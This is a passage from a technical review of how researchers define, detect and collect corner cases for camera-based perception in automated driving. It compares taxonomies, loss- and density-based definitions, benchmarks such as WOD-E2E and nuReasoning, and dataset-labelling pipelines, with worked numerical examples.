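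One of the researchers' worked examples comes from a driving simulator. A car approaches a two-lane roundabout next to a bus. The bus driver lets a cyclist pass, but the bus hides the cyclist from the car, and the car hits the cyclist. The researchers choose the row based on what went wrong. They rule out perception because nobody in the car could have seen the cyclist, and they choose decision making because a driver should allow for hidden road users who have priority.

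The column depends on what an analyst wants to recognise. Rösch and colleagues put collisions in the first column because a sudden change in the car's own speed reveals them. If the car had missed the cyclist by half a metre and nobody had braked, the car's trajectory would look normal. An analyst would then need the cyclist's trajectory to see the near miss, and the position of the bus and the priority rules to understand it. A search for sudden braking would therefore find the crashes but overlook many near misses with the same cause.

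The choice of row is less certain. The table lists a blocked view under the environment, so the hidden cyclist could also go there. Rösch and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a driver dazzled by the low winter sun fails to yield to another car. The cause could be the light, a failure to look carefully or a willingness to take risks, and they suggest putting such a case in several categories.

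Their third example shows how little a trajectory reveals about its cause. They used 13 hours of recordings from 14 cameras at a junction in Braunschweig, where drivers kept making U-turns despite a sign forbidding them. A program found one by checking which trajectories crossed two lines drawn at the entry and exit of the junction. The researchers put it in the knowledge row, which implies that the driver didn't know about the ban. If the driver had seen the sign and turned anyway, the trajectory would be the same, but the U-turn would belong under goals and risk tolerance. They themselves advise against using the knowledge row when only the trajectory and its surroundings are available, because knowledge errors are often impossible to identify from outside.

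### Caution or perception

Schmidt and colleagues divide corner cases into two types, semantic and covariate. They object that a known risk concerns behaviour, not perception, and that a risky scenario fits neither type. An anomalous scenario can fit both, but they note that it may also require a change in behaviour.

Driving more slowly can prevent some collisions that better recognition cannot. Suppose the person steps out 12 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 50 km/h it needs 19 metres to stop, so it will hit the person even if the camera system recognises them in the first frame. At 30 km/h it needs 8.5 metres and stops in time.

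The calculation supports the objection, but the car still needs a basis for deciding when to slow down, because a driving system that crawled past every parked vehicle would be safe but useless. Here, the relevant information is that the trailer hides part of the pavement and that a person could reach the road from there. A segmentation map labels the trailer's pixels as a truck or something similar, but contains no information about the space behind it. Occlusion limits what a perception system can report about the person, but the system can still report which areas are hidden.

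Schmidt and colleagues accept part of this. They use the term "observability corner case" for situations where the current image lacks necessary information, so the system must infer it from earlier frames or prior knowledge. Their example is the rule to drive slowly near parked cars because children may appear. They leave the handling of time to future work, so their detectors don't cover these cases.

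The answer also depends on what engineers count as perception. Rösch and colleagues include predicting other road users' behaviour, so a car that suddenly changes lane without signalling, one of the 2021 paper's anomalous scenarios, is a perception problem if the system could have predicted the move. Schmidt and colleagues judge one image at a time, so for them it is mostly not a perception problem. A sensible division would make planning responsible for speed and perception responsible for reporting road users, their likely movements and the areas hidden from view. Overtaking a cyclist in plain sight would then mainly test planning, while passing the trailer would test both.

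### Rare scenarios in end-to-end driving

An end-to-end model turns camera images into a planned path, often without a separate list of objects that engineers could check. Researchers test these models on rare scenarios, often called "long-tail", by grading the path.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collects such scenarios from the recordings of Waymo, the robotaxi company. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, an automatic search kept 0.1% of the distance. Human reviewers then kept 30% of that, or about 0.03% of all driving. The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds, about 22 hours in total. Its 11 groups include cyclists, vehicles that cut in, and pedestrians hard to see because of occlusion or weather. Another group, debris and animals on the road, would mostly belong to the object level.

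For each scenario, human raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, where a safe and feasible path scores at least 6. If a model's path stays close to one of the three, the model gets that path's score. At 40 km/h or more, close means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds. The score falls quickly outside those limits, but never below 4. The best model that Xu and colleagues describe averaged 7.99, while a lightweight model that uses only three cameras averaged 7.54. An average of 8 could mean a score of 8 in every scenario, or 10 in two thirds of them and 4 in the rest, so it doesn't show how often a model fails badly.

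The test also starts too late to measure caution. As the starting point, the raters chose the first moment when the event was visible and the recorded car had begun to react. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a trailer, the model takes over after the pedestrian has appeared, at the recorded car's speed. A model that would have slowed down two seconds earlier gets no credit.

In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose 20,000 clips of 20 seconds from four American cities. Each clip had to show an unusual object, road condition or event that changed the car's behaviour, for example by making it brake or change lane. A strange vehicle that the car drove past did not count. This requirement is close to the relevance condition in Bolte and colleagues' definition, but it would exclude a hazard that the car failed to react to and escaped by luck.

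The researchers asked vision-language models 16,437 questions about the test clips. The models received images from several cameras and moments. The table shows the share of correct answers in per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model from Google, and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, before and after training on the dataset:

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B after training |
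|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and distances, multiple choice | 69.2 | 41.2 | 92.0 |
| Motion, multiple choice | 72.9 | 71.8 | 92.1 |
| Driving decisions, multiple choice | 54.9 | 53.6 | 70.0 |
| Risks of alternative actions, multiple choice | 38.3 | 44.7 | 81.6 |
| Future path, within 1 metre on average over five seconds | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The trained model picks the right statement about motion nine times out of ten but almost never predicts a path to within a metre, and the scenario level depends on this kind of prediction. A limit of one metre of error over five seconds is strict, and a language model has to write the coordinates as text, which may be a poor format for them. A planner with a separate component for generating paths came within 1.56 metres of the recorded path on average, though it was planning the car's own movement.

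Training the planner on written explanations as well as recorded paths raised its overall planning score from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100. When a similar version also wrote out its reasoning while driving, it took 1.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.2 and did no better. At 50 km/h, a car covers 24 metres in 1.7 seconds, twice the distance to the person in the trailer example.

Training on rare scenarios also seems to matter. The same design scored 65.0 when Huang and colleagues trained it on the paths in their own clips, but only 52.6 when they trained it on NAVSIM, a dataset of mostly routine driving. Differences in cameras and other equipment may explain part of the gap.

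However, the test clips come from the same collection as the training clips and contain the same kinds of event, a large share of them work zones. For a model trained on thousands of work zones, another one is at most a risky scenario. After such training, the scores therefore measure how well the model handles familiar dangers more than how well it handles anomalous scenarios.

### Stated reasons and driven paths

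In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested existing models without training them on the new data. Their 1,000 scenarios include accidents, road closures, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. They gave 10 points for driving like an expert, 7 for the right path at the wrong speed, 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash. They deducted points for an uncomfortable ride. The models that explain their plans in words had average scores between 2.2 and 5.1.

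The researchers write that decision-making, not perception, has long been the bottleneck in such scenarios. Their main evidence is a comparison between the actions a model describes and the path it then produces. Depending on the model, the two disagreed on at least one steering or acceleration action in 50% to 97% of scenarios. This measure is strict, since a single mismatch counts as disagreement. On average, 50% to 77% of the individual actions matched.

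For eight of the ten models, when the described actions and the planned path disagreed, the actions usually scored better. For example, a model might correctly describe slowing down and steering left around a closed lane, but plan a path straight ahead at the same speed. In Rösch and colleagues' table, this would be an execution failure, because the model described a suitable decision but didn't carry it out. It is therefore weak evidence that decision-making is the bottleneck.

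The other two models, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, had the best paths, but those paths got worse when they followed the models' descriptions. Hiding the written reasoning from the part of the model that generates the path hardly changed the results. For these models, an engineer can't use the explanation to tell whether a bad path began with a missed pedestrian or a bad decision.

Tests that ask only about the video have a similar problem. *Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?* (2025) tested 14 models on 10,000 multiple-choice questions about crashes and near-crashes, and none exceeded 40% accuracy under its main scoring method. Those models are now old, and the ones the researchers trained on the benchmark's data improved. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the multiple-choice format can't show whether a model failed to see something,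 reasoned badly or gave its answer in the wrong form.

Researchers could separate the first two causes by asking each question twice, once with the video and once with a correct written description of it. If a model warns about the trailer only when given a description that mentions the hidden pavement, it probably missed that area in the video. If it gives no warning either time, better perception alone won't help.

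## Defining corner cases by the model's errors or its training data

The five levels sort corner cases by what happens in front of the camera or inside it. They do not cover a pedestrian in a green shirt whom a network fails to detect in front of a green hedge, because the camera works and nothing in the picture is unusual. A definition that covers this case has to start from the model. One approach defines corner cases by the errors a model can be expected to make. Another uses only the training data, which reduces the guesswork but again excludes the pedestrian.

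### The method layer

Heidecker and colleagues added a method layer to their scheme in 2021 to cover corner cases that arise from uncertainty in the learned model or in the distribution of its data. Bogdoll and colleagues describe these as cases where a model reaches its limits, for example because it lacks knowledge due to incomplete training data. They contrast this layer with the others, in which an expert describes the corner case. Breitenstein and colleagues similarly distinguish external corner cases, which occur in the world, from internal ones, which come from software malfunctions such as a missed object.

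The layer had no levels until 2024, when an extension of the scheme divided it into three, based on the stages of developing a model. The table's invented examples show three reasons why a network might miss a cyclist.

| Level | Source of the problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Wrong labels, noise, imbalance or deliberate manipulation in the data | Annotators labelled some of the cyclists in the training images as pedestrians |
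| Model | The network's design, or gaps in what it has learned | The network shrinks the image so much that a distant cyclist disappears |
| Deployment | A mismatch between training and actual use | The camera on the new car sits lower than the one that recorded the training images |

Some of the boundaries between levels are doubtful. The input level includes adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to a human, to change a network's output. But an alteration that fools one network may not fool another, so adversarial examples could just as reasonably go in the model level.

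The deployment level also overlaps with the domain level. Both cover a network that was trained on summer streets and then used in snow. The levels are meant to differ by cause, because a case belongs to the domain level if the world has changed and to the deployment level if the training covered only part of the existing conditions. The images can be identical, so an annotator would need to know what the developers intended the system to handle.

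The method layer helps trace a failure to its cause, but it doesn't help much with finding failures because it gives no rule for deciding which images in a recording are corner cases for a given network.

### Expected loss weighted by relevance

A definition from 2024 supplies such a rule. It counts an input as a corner case if even the best available answer has a high expected cost for the driving task. For a classifier, the condition is:

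smallest value, over all answers a, of Σ w(y) × l(y, a) × p(y) > τ

The sum runs over the possible true classes y. Here p(y) is the probability of class y given the image, and l(y, a) is the loss from answering a when the true class is y. The weight w(y) expresses relevance and can also depend on the image and on circumstances such as distance or weather. The developers choose the threshold τ.

In this invented example, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. The weight is 10 for anything within 20 metres and 1 for anything beyond 100 metres, and the threshold is 1.

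| Input | Network's probabilities | Smallest expected loss | Weight | Weighted loss | Corner case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pedestrian at 15 m | Person 60%, pole 40% | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Blurred pedestrian at 120 m | Person 60%, pole 40% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | No |
| Kangaroo at 15 m | Vegetation 98%, person 2% | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | No |

For the blurred pedestrian, the answer "person" has a 40% chance of being wrong and "pole" has a 60% chance, so the smallest expected loss is 0.4. The two pedestrians get sensible scores, but the kangaroo gets the lowest of the three, even though it is right in front of the car and the network is about to treat it as a bush. Because the network is wrongly confident, the expected loss is almost zero.

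The rule therefore depends on good probabilities. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 98% of the pixels it labels with 98% confidence are correct. Developers often calibrate a network by temperature scaling, which divides all its raw scores by one number chosen using validation images. Dividing by 1.5 would lower the 98% for vegetation to about 93% and raise the kangaroo's weighted loss to 0.7, which is still below the threshold. Temperature scaling also works only for images that resemble the validation set. A network can be perfectly calibrated on images of European streets and still mislabel every kangaroo, because those images contain no kangaroos that would lower its measured accuracy.

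Perfect probabilities wouldn't solve the problem either, because the smallest expected loss would then measure only how ambiguous the image is. For a sharp photograph of a kangaroo, if "kangaroo" were one of the possible answers, its true probability would be 100% and the smallest expected loss would be zero. But the description that accompanies the formula requires that more examples of the same kind should improve the model. More kangaroo images would do that, while more blurs that could be either a person or a pole probably wouldn't. So the formula and the description agree only if p(y) also reflects gaps in what the model has learned. If the network gave each of its 19 classes a probability of about 5% for an unfamiliar object, every answer would have a 95% chance of being wrong, and the kangaroo's weighted loss would be 9.5.

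The answer with the lowest expected loss can also differ from the one the network gives. Suppose a figure 15 metres away has a 20% probability of being a person and an 80% probability of being a pole, and that missing a person has a weight of 10 while mistaking a pole for a person has a weight of 1. The expected loss is then 0.8 for the answer "person" and 2 for "pole". The smaller value is below the threshold, so this isn't a corner case. But a segmentation network picks the more likely class, so it would answer "pole". A team that wants to find its network's dangerous mistakes would do better to calculate the loss of the answer the network gives.

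Schmidt and colleagues object that the relevance weights are ambiguous and that the result depends on a specific model. They are right about the weights, because raising the weight for distant objects from 1 to 3 would turn the far pedestrian into a corner case (0.4 × 3 = 1.2), and the definition does not determine which weight is correct. The definition's original demonstration used synthetic data with two features and two classes, which shows how weights shift the result but not how to choose them for a street. The dependence on a model is less of a fault, because a company looking for the weaknesses of its own network wants results specific to that network.

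### Estimating relevance on Cityscapes

The experiment with three images per type of corner case, which Breitenstein and colleagues ran in 2023, shows one way of setting the weights. They changed the intersection over union so that some errors count more than others:

weighted IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + sum of the weights of all wrong pixels)

A pedestrian with 800 correctly labelled pixels and 300 wrong ones has an ordinary IoU of 73%. If every wrong pixel has a weight of 2, the weighted IoU is 800/1,400, or 57%. With a weight of 0.5, it is 84%. Correct pixels always have a weight of 1, since they pose no risk.

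The weight of a pixel combines five criteria:

- Crowding: how many people and riders appear in the surrounding area of 128 by 256 pixels.
- Uncertainty: one minus the network's highest class probability.
- Unusual position: how rarely the predicted class appears at that place in the Cityscapes training images.
- Time to collision: how soon the car would reach the object, using the dataset's depth data, a speed of 50 km/h and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds. Errors closer than about 45 metres get extra weight.
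- Cost of the confusion: how severe the resulting injuries could be, expressed in money. Labelling a person as drivable road is the most expensive mistake.

The researchers assume the same speed for everything, so their time to collision only measures distance. A lorry driving ahead at the car's own speed gets the same weight as a parked one at the same distance. The uncertainty criterion lowers the weight of confident mistakes, so it would discount the kangaroo, as the expected loss does. The other criteria may make up for this, since the kangaroo is close and vegetation rarely appears in the middle of the road.

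The weights barely changed the mIoU on the whole validation set, which was 80.2% before and 80.4% after. On the selected corner cases, it fell from 74.1% to 72.3%. The drop was largest for domain-level images, at 5.1 points, followed by collective anomalies at 2.3, contextual anomalies at 1.3 and hardware faults at 0.5. The score rose by 0.8 points for the physical level and 0.3 for the object level. Breitenstein and colleagues take a drop to mean that the type of corner case is relevant to the network, and they conclude that domain shifts and collective anomalies matter most.

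With only three images per type, this ranking could easily change. The researchers' object-level example, a crowded scene with a dog and a stroller, lost 3.6 points even though the type as a whole gained slightly. Weighting also raises the score whenever the errors are mostly in places to which the criteria give little weight, even if the network did poorly. The researchers call an overexposed image irrelevant to their network because weighting raised its score from 41.9% to 43.0%, but both figures are far below the average of 61.5% for a single validation image. The errors in that image may matter less for driving, but the overexposure could still have caused them.

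In a more convincing test, the researchers simulated a dangerous mistake by relabelling part of a person as road in a segmentation map. The altered map had an ordinary mIoU of 60.7%, close to the average for one image, so the mistake would have gone unnoticed. Its weighted mIoU was 56.0%. But they don't give the map's weighted score before the change, so some of the gap may come from other errors in the same image.

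The weighted IoU needs a hand-labelled map for comparison, so it can only find corner cases in annotated recordings. A program can estimate the expected loss while the car is driving, but the estimate is only as good as the network's estimate of its own uncertainty.

### Near-zero probability in the training data

Schmidt and colleagues avoid both weights and errors. They call an image x with labels y a corner case if its probability under the training data is close to zero, or P(x, y) ≈ 0. Two kinds follow from this:

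- In a semantic corner case, the labels are new, so P(y) ≈ 0, and so is part of the image. The image as a whole still looks like the training data. An example is a bear on an otherwise ordinary street.
- In a covariate corner case, the image as a whole is new, so P(x) ≈ 0, but the training labels cover its content, so P(y) > 0. An example is the same street, without the bear, in snow.

A bear in the snow is both. The definition also accounts for the sensor, because x is what the sensor records, not the scene itself. It therefore fits cases like the black car that disappears from a lidar scan but is clearly visible in a camera image.

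The researchers argue that the two kinds, together with a category for missing information, can describe every corner case in the older schemes. The fit varies:

| Level | Kind | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Covariate | Poorly for local outliers, since a covariate case affects the whole image and a dead pixel affects one spot |
| Domain | Covariate | Well |
| Object | Semantic | Well for new classes, less well for odd versions of known ones |
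| Scene | Semantic | Poorly, since the objects and their labels are known |
| Scenario | Partly either | A risky scenario is neither, and the others may also need earlier frames or a change in behaviour |

The scene level is the weakest match. In a photograph of a demonstration, every person has a label that is common in the training data. y can be new only if it stands for the whole label map, with its hundreds of people, instead of the list of classes in it. But then almost every street has a new y, because no two maps are alike. The object level has a similar problem. Schmidt and colleagues count unfamiliar versions of known categories as semantic cases, but a three-wheeled delivery van correctly labeled "car" doesn't have a new label.

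The definition doesn't require a corner case to be relevant, so a hot-air balloon above the rooftops is as much a semantic corner case as a bear in the lane. Bolte and colleagues' definition would exclude the balloon. Leaving out relevance makes the definition easier to apply, since nobody has to choose weights, but a search based on it will return many harmless images. The definition can also exclude objects that the network consistently overlooks. The pedestrian in the green shirt belongs to a common class and appears in common weather, so he isn't a corner case if people often stand in front of hedges in the training data.

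### Detecting covariate cases

The framework that Schmidt and colleagues built on this definition has one branch for each kind. The covariate branch gives each image a single score in four steps:

1. The encoder, the first part of a segmentation network, turns the image into a grid of features with many channels.
2. A program averages each channel over the grid, which leaves one list of numbers per image.
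3. It compares this list with the lists from all the training images. One version measures the distance to the 50th-nearest training image. The other fits a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the training lists and calculates the density at the new one.
4. It reports a corner case if the distance is too large or the density too low.

They trained a network called U3HS on Cityscapes and tested whether the score separated Cityscapes images from those in five other datasets. For comparison, they also averaged the uncertainty over all pixels for U3HS and for a second network, Prior2Former. The table gives the AUROC in per cent:

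| Test images | Gaussian mixture | Nearest neighbours | Mean uncertainty, U3HS | Mean uncertainty, Prior2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Driving Dataset | 99.8 | 99.8 | 9.5 | 70.2 |
| A2D2, from Germany | 99.9 | 99.9 | 37.0 | 18.5 |
| ACDC | 99.9 | 99.9 | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 99.1 | 98.9 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 84.5 | 85.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 |

The feature-based scores are far better than the mean uncertainty, which often does worse than chance. An AUROC of 9.5% means that U3HS assigned lower uncertainty to a random Indian image than to a random Cityscapes image about nine times out of ten. Schmidt and colleagues explain that averaging hides patterns within the image, and that both networks estimate uncertainty in a way that suits small unknown objects. This could explain results near 50%, but a result of 9.5% requires uncertainty to be consistently lower on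 the unfamiliar images. Reversing the score wouldn't be a general solution, because Prior2Former's mean uncertainty was correctly higher for the Indian images than for Cityscapes, but lower for A2D2.

Fog was the exception for the feature-based scores, so the researchers tested its three densities separately. They don't say which class is positive for FPR95, but the table assumes it is the foggy images because that fits their figures. All values except density are percentages.

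| Fog density β | AUROC | FPR95: clear images wrongly flagged | mIoU, Prior2Former | mIoU, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67.8 | 84.3 | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 0.01 | 87.2 | 44.8 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 0.02 | 98.5 | 7.0 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

The three AUROC values average 84.5%, the same as the result for Foggy Cityscapes as a whole, so the main test probably mixed all three densities. The detector finds dense fog almost as reliably as it finds Indian streets, but it is less reliable with light fog, which changes the image much less. At the lightest setting, the dark coat 100 metres away would differ from the wall behind it by about 49 grey levels, compared with 11 at the densest.

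Schmidt and colleagues argue that a detector should behave this way. Lightly foggy images are close to the training data, so their probability isn't near zero, and they do little harm to the segmentation. The argument is reasonable for fog but risky as a general principle, because the detector can never be wrong if a missed image counts as evidence that the image was close to the training data.

An independent measure of harm would avoid the circularity, and mIoU is a fair choice. The researchers report correlations between detection and mIoU with absolute values from 0.93 to 0.99. But with only three fog densities, the absolute value must exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. They also give no mIoU for clear images in this comparison, so it shows that mIoU is about seven points lower in dense fog than in light fog, but not how much light fog lowers it.

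They tested simulated sensor faults in a similar way. One test placed white boxes of 20 sizes on Cityscapes images, covering from 0.7% to 11.9% of the image area. Detection improved with box size, with a rank correlation of 0.997 between box area and AUROC. Another test, with 50 strengths of random noise, gave a correlation of 0.991. They conclude that the method can rank the severity of such faults.

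That holds only within the range they tested, because they left out the smaller boxes that the detector could not reliably find. On a full Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, the smallest box they kept would be about 121 pixels on each side, far larger than a speck of dirt that can hide a distant pedestrian.

### Unknown objects, with and without fog

Schmidt and colleagues tested the semantic branch less thoroughly. This branch uses U3HS or Prior2Former to mark regions where the network has too little evidence for any known class. They show that both networks pick out a bear and a frisbee in photographs from COCO, a general image collection, and refer to earlier papers for measurements. A few successful examples are not enough to estimate an error rate, and neither object was on a road.

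On the foggy version of Lost & Found, going from clear weather to the densest fog lowered the average precision for obstacles by 5.7 points to 50.1% for U3HS but raised it by 3 points to 69.6% for Prior2Former. Fog may have helped Prior2Former by hiding distant background that would otherwise cause false alarms, while nearer obstacles remained visible.

On the same images, the Gaussian mixture detected fog with an AUROC of 60.5%, 70.3% and 88.2% at the three densities. Each value is lower than the Cityscapes value at the same density, so a detector that recognises dense fog on one set of streets may do noticeably worse on another.

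These are separate results for the two branches. A lost tyre in dense fog is a combined corner case, so the framework would have to flag both the tyre and the fog. The researchers don't report how often it flagged both in the same image. If each branch caught 90% of its cases and the misses were independent, both would succeed in 81% of the images. The share could be lower if fog made the tyre harder to find, as it did for U3HS.

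### When retraining removes the label

Under both definitions, an input can stop being a corner case. The expected-loss definition no longer covers an input once its weighted loss drops below the threshold, and the training-data definition no longer covers it once the developers add similar examples. Schmidt and colleagues accept this and see it as a way to resolve corner cases, either by selecting specific recordings for the dataset or by altering existing images to imitate the expected disturbance.

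This is sensible for development, because a list of corner cases should get shorter as the team deals with them. But adding data doesn't always solve the problem. HRNet, the network from the 2021 tests on ACDC, did much worse at night than in snow, even after training on labelled images of both. Night was no longer a corner case for that network under the definition by training data, but a good deal of it still was under any definition based on errors.

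The definition also has no threshold for "approximately zero", so it isn't clear how many training examples stop something from being a corner case. If developers add one picture of a bear to 3,000 training images, bears appear in about 0.03% of them. On a strict reading, bears would no longer be corner cases, even though one picture seems unlikely to teach the network much about bears seen from behind or at dusk.

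Under the expected-loss definition, an image that has stopped being a corner case can become one again. Retraining a network on snow may make it slightly worse at something else, so an image it handled last month may again count as a corner case even though the training data only grew. A company that reports its number of corner cases over time therefore has to state which model version and training data it used. Otherwise, a falling number could mean that the network improved, that someone added a few training images, or that the threshold changed.

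### What a low density means

Taken literally, the definition by training data makes every new image a corner case, because an empirical distribution gives probability only to the examples in the dataset, and no new photograph matches an old one pixel for pixel. The framework avoids this by comparing averaged features, so that similar images count as neighbours. But the features come from a particular network, so another encoder could produce different neighbours. Schmidt and colleagues criticise the relevance-weighted definition for depending on a specific model, but their own detector also depends on one.

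Density also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the training images are spread evenly in average brightness from 1 to 100, so that no brightness is rarer than any other. If an engineer measures the logarithm of brightness instead, the density becomes proportional to brightness. It is then a hundred times as high at 100 as at 1, so the dark images look like corner cases even though the images haven't changed.

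With many features, an image can have a high density and still be unlike anything in the training data. Suppose each training image has 1,000 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Nearly all the images then lie about 32 (√1,000) from the centre, and any two of them are about 45 (√2,000) apart. An image with the average value for every feature would lie at the centre, where the density is highest but there are no training images. It would be closer to each training image than they are to one another, so it would also count as ordinary by the nearest-neighbour score.

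Real features aren't independent, so this only shows what could happen. Fog evidently didn't cause such a failure here, even though it makes images more uniform, which might push their features towards the average. The AUROC stayed above 50% at every density of fog and rose as the fog got thicker. That is reassuring for U3HS in fog, but developers would have to check other cases separately, such as a lens covered in mud or a different encoder.

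### Bad weather or a different camera

The detector could reach an AUROC above 99% on ACDC without recognising bad weather, because the ACDC images also come from Swiss streets and a different camera. Either difference could be enough to separate the datasets.

The results give some reason to suspect that the detector responds partly to differences between cameras. Schmidt and colleagues include A2D2 as a minor domain shift, and it comes from Germany, as most of Cityscapes does. Yet the detector separated it from Cityscapes as well as it separated ACDC's snow and darkness. The researchers suggest that camera differences explain the slightly lower result for Rainy Cityscapes, which consists of Cityscapes images with artificial rain. This implies that the other datasets were easier to separate partly because their cameras were different.

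The camera can't be the whole explanation, because the detector found artificial rain with an AUROC of 99% and the densest artificial fog with 98.5% in images from the original camera. However, software added the rain and fog, and a detector may pick up artifacts that real rain and fog don't produce.

An alarm for a new camera isn't a mistake under the researchers' definition, since the sensor is part of what determines x. But a carmaker that switched camera suppliers could get an alarm for every frame on a sunny day, even if the segmentation was as good as before. It would then be unable to tell from the alarms when it started to snow.

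Sakaridis and colleagues also photographed the places in ACDC in clear weather, so the detector can be tested on those images. If it flags them as readily as the adverse-condition images, it is responding to the Swiss setting or the camera rather than to the adverse conditions. The night images would give the fairest comparison, because they are the only adverse-condition images taken with the camera in front of the windscreen, as the clear ones were.

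## Using the levels to collect and select data

A film crew can stage the example situations given for each level. A company can label its existing recordings with the level names, and use the methods recommended for each level to help choose which detector to run on a large archive.

The first approach was to stage corner cases and record them. In 2019, Bolte and colleagues planned to do this next because they had no labelled corner cases on which to measure their detector. Two years later, *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* presented its list of examples almost as "stage directions". The approach still has followers. In June 2025, TU Braunschweig's *Workshop on Ensuring and Validating Safety for Automated Vehicles* opened with an invited talk by Krzysztof Czarnecki on a "taxonomy-driven" dataset of edge cases.

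### Staging the person behind the trailer

In the 2021 paper's trailer scene, a large construction trailer stands on the right-hand side of a street. As the camera car drives alongside, a person completely hidden by the trailer steps onto the road in front of it. To film this, a crew needs a performer or dummy, a trailer tall enough to hide them, and a road closed to other traffic. The crew should also film the same drive with nobody behind the trailer, because otherwise a network trained on the recordings could learn to raise an alarm at every construction trailer.

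For scenarios, annotations have to record where in the image the corner case is and when it happens, and the paper suggests labelling whole frames over a time span. It also proposes giving detectors extra credit for noticing people at the edge of the visible area. This requires a mask for each frame showing which pixels were hidden or out of view in the previous frame, in addition to the usual outline of the person.

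This work produces very little footage of the event itself. If the person steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, the car covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, which is about 14 of the 600 frames in a one-minute recording at ten frames per second.

The team also has to decide when the time span begins. If it begins with the first visible pixel of the person, a warning about the hidden pavement one second earlier counts as a false alarm. If it begins when the trailer comes into view, that warning counts as correct, but so does an alarm from a detector that reacts to any trailer. The team can use the recordings without a person to distinguish these two detectors only if it first decides whether a hidden but empty pavement should trigger a warning.

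Staging has drawbacks that better annotation can't fix. In *Improving Neural Networks for Automated Driving using Corner Cases and Sensorfusion*, Kowol (2023) points out that deliberately creating dangerous situations puts the crew at risk. A closed site allows the crew to follow traffic law but reproduces real traffic only to a limited extent. Li and colleagues, who built CODA, describe the staged Lost and Found recordings as "small objects in artificial scenes".

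### Labelling recordings that already exist

A cheaper option is to add labels to an existing dataset. *Additional BDD100K Context Annotations* (Heidecker, Fuchs et al., 2023) does this for about 80,000 images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset with boxes around road users. It adds 11 attributes: time of day, sky, illumination, precipitation, infrastructure, road, tunnel, construction site, clear windscreen, light exposure and reflections. A developer can use these to measure how well an object detector performs in specific conditions, such as on wet roads at night.

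The attributes describe conditions instead of naming levels, but many fit the two lowest levels. Time of day, precipitation and infrastructure belong to the domain level, while the windscreen and light exposure belong to the pixel level. Because the windscreen and the road have separate entries, users can search for a dirty windscreen separately from a wet street. No attribute marks an unknown object or a dangerous event.

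*Context Information for Corner Case Detection in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Susetzky and colleagues, 2023) explains that some combinations of attributes have few or no images. The researchers assume that most detectors will perform poorly on these combinations. Even if each of the 11 attributes had only two values, there would be 2,048 combinations with an average of 39 images each, and the real spread is bound to be uneven. If 5% of the images showed rain, 5% a dirty windscreen and 2% a construction site, and these were independent, only four images would show all three. The researchers suggest training separate models to recognise such conditions and using them to find more examples in other recordings.

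*WildDash* (2018) applies the same idea to testing. It labels the visual hazards in each test image and uses the labels to measure how well a network performs under each hazard.

### From a spreadsheet to a detector's mistakes

Tülleners, Moers and colleagues (2023), in *A Semi-Automated Corner Case Detection and Evaluation Pipeline*, went further and linked a list of corner cases to a dataset and a detector. Their method has four steps:

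1. Experts enter corner cases in a spreadsheet, with the cause, the level and the sensors affected. A case can have several levels, so rain can count as both a physical problem and a domain shift.
2. Engineers describe each case in a machine-readable ontology. A traffic jam, for example, becomes at least ten vehicles driving in the same direction as the camera car, which is moving slowly.
3. A program turns these descriptions into search conditions and looks for matching labels in the dataset.
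4. Another program compares the matches with a detector's output. An expected corner case counts as confirmed if the detector missed the object.

The researchers searched the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, for seven corner cases. These were glare from oncoming headlights, traffic jams, people in wheelchairs, traffic cones, and three effects of rain or reflections on lidar and radar. The search returned about 32,000 of 122,778 labelled objects, 2,025 of 6,019 frames and 83 of 150 scenes, so more than half of the scenes contained at least one of these supposedly rare cases.

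Rain caused much of this. nuScenes has no weather label, so the program had to search short, informal descriptions of each 20-second scene. A simple search for "rain" also finds "no rain", a problem the researchers reduced with language-processing tools. But every frame of a rainy scene still counted as a match, and the two cases that relied on the word "rain" returned identical data.

The search found no wheelchairs at all, which may be its most useful result, because it tells the team what to record next.

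CenterFusion, a detector that uses camera and radar data, missed 57% of the selected objects on average. Tülleners and colleagues had expected about 50% because the network's overall nuScenes score was 0.449. However, that score also reflects errors in position, size, orientation and speed, so it can't be converted into an expected miss rate. The miss rate on the remaining 91,000 or so objects would be a better comparison. The study also used a strict matching rule, which counted a detection only if its centre was within 50 cm of the labelled centre, so the network may have detected some of the "missed" objects but placed them slightly wrong. The 57% is therefore weak evidence that the seven descriptions picked out unusually difficult objects.

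A search by label can find only objects that annotators have labelled. The spreadsheet lists traffic cones at the object level, as unusual objects, and the program could find them only because nuScenes annotators had labelled them. It would have missed an animal with no label in the dataset. The pipeline also leaves out the scenario level because the ontology describes single moments.

### Searching an unlabelled archive

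To find corner cases in unlabelled recordings, a company has to run a detector on them. The 2021 paper gives this as a main use of corner case detection, alongside warnings in the car. It also matches detection methods to levels, which shows why one detector isn't enough. A classifier can find overexposed frames and a count of people can find demonstrations, but both would miss an unusual object such as a bear.

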